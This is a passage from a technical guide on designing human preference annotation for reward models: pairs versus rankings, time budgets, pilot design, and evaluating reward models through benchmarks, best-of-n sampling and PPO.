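If annotators rank the lower places as carefully as the top ones, an hour of ranking nine items is worth two hours of comparing pairs. With a 30% decline, rankings of four fall to 41, no better than pairs, and rankings of nine fall to about half the value of pairs. Rankings of three beat pairs in every column, so they are a reasonable default for a developer who hasn't measured the decline.

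The times are assumed but plausible. They make a ranking of four take 2.3 times as long as a pair, which is between the ratios Ou and colleagues found in their experiment for summaries (1.7) and photos (3.1). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a reward model project with fewer than 20 trained annotators, reports that a pair takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70. Because this range is so wide, developers should time their own annotators before choosing K.

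### How reading time and new prompts change the answer

If reading a response takes t seconds and a comparison takes c seconds, a ranking of four worth v pair equivalents yields more per hour than pairs when

$$\frac{v}{4t+5c} > \frac{1}{2t+c}$$

With no decline, v is 3.83 and ranking is better as long as c is less than 3.1t. With a 30% decline, v is 2.39 and c must be less than 0.3t, which is 12 seconds when reading takes 40. Ranking is therefore better for long responses only if annotators can compare them from memory. If they have to reread parts of each response, c grows along with t and the advantage can disappear.

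Ranking has a larger advantage over pairwise comparison when the prompt is long and the responses are short. At a reading speed of 40 seconds for an average response in Meta's chat data, a post in OpenAI's summary data takes 57 seconds to read and a summary takes 6. Annotators would then produce 46 pair equivalents per hour by comparing pairs and 105 by ranking four summaries at a time. Even with the 30% decline, they would produce 66 by ranking four.

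These figures leave out the benefit of covering more prompts. Suppose each new prompt is worth an extra u pair equivalents because it teaches the reward model about another kind of request. In the original example, an hour of pairs is then worth 40(1 + u), and an hour of rankings of four is worth 17.1(3.83 + u). Pairs are worth more if u is above 1.1, or above 0.7 if consistency declines by 10% per choice.

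### Experiments on prompts and responses

Two experiments tested whether more prompts or more responses per prompt work better, and they reached opposite results. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to recognise correct solutions to maths problems. They varied the number of questions up to 11,000 and the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. A training set of 55,000 solutions could therefore contain five solutions to each of 11,000 questions or 40 solutions to each of 1,375. For training sets of equal size, more questions consistently worked better, and the gap was wider when the reward model chose among 64 solutions than among four.

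That result doesn't settle the choice between two responses and four, because every question had at least five solutions. The labels also marked each solution as right or wrong, so they contained no rankings.

In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) fixed the number of labelled responses at 48,000 or 6,000 and trained language models directly on the rankings. With 48,000 responses, one small model averaged a score of 53.8 when trained on pairs, 54.7 on rankings of three and 55.3 on rankings of four. Rankings of four beat pairs in all 12 settings tested.

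However, the experiment favours longer rankings in several ways. A reward model supplied the labels, so the lower ranks were as reliable as the top ones. The budget counted responses but not the work of sorting them. One of the two training methods used only the top response to each prompt, and it improved from 52.6 to 55.1 because the best of four responses is a better example to imitate than the best of two. That improvement doesn't show how much a reward model learns from a ranking.

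Search engines offer a rough parallel. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports that a fixed number of relevance labels produced better top results when spread over more queries. Hou's experiment is the closer match for reward models, so the evidence leans towards more prompts. But neither experiment used human rankings or gave a value for u.

A developer can also get more from an hour of annotation by choosing which responses to show. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs whose predicted rewards are close and spending more of the budget in early rounds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing two equally good responses gives 2.4 times as much information as comparing two with a reward gap of 2. But the paper used simulated annotators and assumed that every pair uses the same amount of the budget. If people take 2.4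 times as long over close pairs, the benefit disappears. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also found that choosing pairs for their expected information helped when the annotation budget was tight.

Sun and colleagues instead favour comparing responses to different prompts. They prove, under assumptions about how response quality varies, that these pairs tend to differ more in quality than pairs from the same prompt, so annotators make fewer mistakes. But easier comparisons also provide less information about how large the difference in quality is.

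### Repeat judgments and scores

A second judgment of the same pair is worth about as much as a first judgment of a new one, but it doesn't cover a new prompt, so new prompts are usually a better use of the budget for training. Repeats are mainly useful for measuring reliability, which takes fairly few. If annotators agree about 75% of the time, about 290 repeated pairs are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within 5 percentage points.

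If an annotator who has just ranked four responses takes 5 seconds to score each one, scoring all four reduces the number of prompts completed per hour by 9%, and scoring only one reduces it by 2%. A different annotator would take 45 seconds per score, including the time to read the response.

The following table shows one way to divide 1,000 hours, using the same times.

| Use | Hours | What the hours buy |
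|---|---|---|
| Pilot of two formats | 200 | 4,000 pairs and 1,700 rankings of four |
| Test set, with three annotators per item | 75 | 500 pairs and 210 rankings of four |
| Repeats by the same annotator | 15 | 300 pairs and 125 rankings of four |
| Human comparison of best-of-n outputs | 10 | 400 pairs |
| Main collection, with one scored response per prompt | 700 | 26,500 pairs, 16,300 rankings of three or 11,700 rankings of four |

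The developer can train the final reward model on the pilot data from both formats, so the pilot uses up less of the budget than it seems to. A developer with only 100 hours should probably skip the pilot, collect pairs or rankings of three, and keep the repeats and a small test set.

### Designing the pilot

The pilot should differ between its two arms only in the format. For a test of pairs against rankings of four, the developer can proceed as follows:

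1. Draw one list of prompts from the requests the model will actually receive, generate four responses to each, and replace near-duplicates.
2. Split the list at random into two halves. Half of the annotators compare pairs from the first half and rank responses from the second, while the others do the reverse. Everyone then works in both formats, and nobody sees the same prompt twice.
3. Randomize which format each annotator starts with, the order of the responses on the screen, and which two of the four responses form the pair.
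4. Pay for the same number of hours in each format and stop when the time runs out.
5. Train a reward model on each arm's data, starting from the same language model and spending the same effort on tuning. Repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

In equal time, the pair arm covers 4,000 prompts and the ranking arm covers 1,700. This is an advantage of pairs, so the main comparison should include it. To measure how much the extra prompts contribute to the result, the developer can train another reward model on only the pairs whose prompts the ranking arm also reached. If this model does much worse than the one trained on all the pairs, new prompts are valuable.

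The same design can test whether adding scores helps. Annotators score the responses in a random half of the ranking tasks, and the time they spend scoring is counted. The developer then compares a reward model trained on the scored half with one trained on the unscored half, which will contain slightly more rankings because no time was spent on scoring.

When an outside company supplies the annotators, Lambert describes a typical contract as six weekly batches. The first weeks are for calibration, and developers discard more of the early data for poor quality. The best time for a pilot is the second or third week. A pilot in the first week would partly measure how quickly annotators learn the instructions for each format, and by the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model. The training and testing software has to be ready before the pilot starts.

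### Comparing agreement and predictions

Repeat agreement is the quickest outcome to measure, as long as the developer compares equally close pairs in the two formats. But high agreement shows only that people are consistent, and people can consistently prefer longer answers even when they are no better.

The developer should next compare how well the reward models predict human judgments on new prompts. Bansal and colleagues found that an evaluation can favour models trained on data in the same format, so the test set should contain both pairs and rankings. Accuracy is enough if only the order of the items matters, but if the gaps between items matter too, the developer should also compare the loss, which penalises a reward model for being too confident.

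Small differences in accuracy are hard to detect. If the two reward models disagree on 15% of the test pairs, a test with 500 pairs will usually detect a difference of 5 percentage points, but will miss a difference of 3.5 points about half the time. Each ranking in the test set implies six pairs and adds some precision, but much less than six independent pairs would.

Small differences in accuracy can still matter. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, consider a learned reward that equals the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the reward model orders a share a of random pairs correctly, one can show that the real share of any increase in the learned reward is

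$$\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

Half of the apparent improvement is real at 75% accuracy, rising to 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with true quality, which is higher than agreement with one noisy annotator. The formula is only a guide, because Wen and colleagues also found reward models with similar accuracy that behaved very differently under heavy optimization.

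A developer who needs a reward threshold must also test whether reward levels are comparable across prompts, because accuracy within each prompt doesn't measure this. *Poolwise* (2026) examined 17 released reward models on 356 single-turn prompts. All 17 gave lower average rewards to responses when the prompt was long, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The developer can compare average rewards with average human scores for each type of prompt to see whether such a difference reflects worse answers or only a shift in reward level.

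### How many responses each test prompt needs

Wen and colleagues studied this question with simulated preferences. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the substitute's accuracy on a test set. They also measured how much the true quality of a language model's outputs improved when they optimized those outputs for the substitute's reward, either by picking the best of 1,280 responses or with PPO.

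On the original RewardBench pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and the final result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. In a separate test, using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, at no extra cost.

The researchers then fixed the annotation budget, measured by the comparisons needed to sort each prompt's responses, and added noise to the simulated choices. Using more responses per prompt predicted best-of-n results better, but the gains soon shrank. For PPO, using more responses had no significant advantage.

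Their budget leaves out reading time. With the times assumed earlier, each comparison takes 90 seconds in a separate pair but only 42 in a ranking of four, so a budget measured in hours would favour larger sets more. But the simulated annotators never got tired, and fatigue would favour smaller sets.

These results concern evaluating reward models, not training them. A modest range of prompts may be enough for a test set to distinguish better reward models from worse ones, but training data have to cover everything the reward model needs to learn. A developer could sensibly train on pairs and test on rankings of four.

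Several benchmarks have also moved beyond pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. In five areas, the reward model has to give its highest reward to the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score on pairs. The sixth contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between correct and wrong answers than among the correct ones. Few other tests examine gaps as well as order.

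Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and used each one to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on the other benchmarks was 0.87. This is strong, but the reward models varied much more in quality than the two arms of a pilot usually will. RewardBench 2 also uses new and harder prompts than the original RewardBench, so we can't tell from the correlation how much the four-response format contributed.

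*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a larger benchmark, with 18,593 prompts and about six responses to each, and checked it against actual training results. Among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after RLHF, so a developer shouldn't choose between two formats based on a difference of a point or two on a public benchmark.

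Benchmarks for images and video now also use sets of four. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports that a reward model trained to judge several responses together picked the best of four image-and-text responses 52.5% of the time, against 41.2% for one trained to judge them singly. Using the first model in GRPO training also improved open-ended answers, but one successful reward model isn't enough to show how well best-of-four scores predict such gains.

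### Judging the outputs

Best-of-n sampling tests which responses a reward model rates highest, without having to run reinforcement learning. The developer draws 16 responses to each of several hundred new prompts, and each arm's reward model scores them. Where the top-scoring responses differ, annotators compare them without knowing which arm each came from. 400 comparisons are usually enough to distinguish a true win rate of 57% from 50%, but they will distinguish 55% from 50% only about half the time. Some annotators should score the responses separately instead, since a comparison could favour the arm trained on pairs.

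*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a way to measure chance variation with little computation. It compares collection methods at the same labelling budget on 1,000 held-out prompts with eight responses each, averaging the results over 50 runs. That many runs are practical because each trains only a final layer on a frozen language model. The paper divides one method's advantage over another by the weaker method's gain over random choice. If random picks average 5.0, the weaker method's picks 6.0 and the stronger method's 6.2, the improvement is 20%. The judges were two other reward models, so a pilot still needs people for the final comparison.

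Reinforcement learning is the most realistic test, but it may not show a difference between the arms. Malik and colleagues trained a language model by PPO with 17 different reward models. The poorest reward models gave worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave similar results. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, even if both were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts. The reward models in both arms should therefore start from the language model they will be used to train, because a mismatch may hide any effect of the format.

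The developer should judge the trained models by their answers rather than by the reward they reach. Hou and colleagues saw rewards rise steadily during training while performance on most reasoning tasks levelled off. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Recording response length in both arms makes it easy to spot rewards that rise this way.

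### Warning signs in the pilot data

| Sign | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators repeat their choices in separate pairs but not within rankings | The lists are too long | Use a smaller K or collect only the top places |
| The reward model predicts judgments of new responses to pilot prompts, but not of responses to new prompts | Too few prompts | Collect more prompts with fewer responses each |
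| Most scores are at the top of the scale | The scale doesn't separate current responses | Use graded comparisons or redefine the top scores |
| Time per response and agreement both fall during a session | Tired annotators | Shorten the sessions |
| The reward model favours the longer response more often than people do | Length bias | Add pairs in which the shorter response is better |
| Each arm wins only when tested in its own format | People apply different standards in the two formats | Rewrite the instructions and test again |
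| More data of the same kind no longer improve predictions | Poor labels or repetitive prompts | Check the quality before buying more |

Even a very large amount of extra data can fail to help. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set produced almost no gain, while performance rose steadily as the developers added curated pairs.
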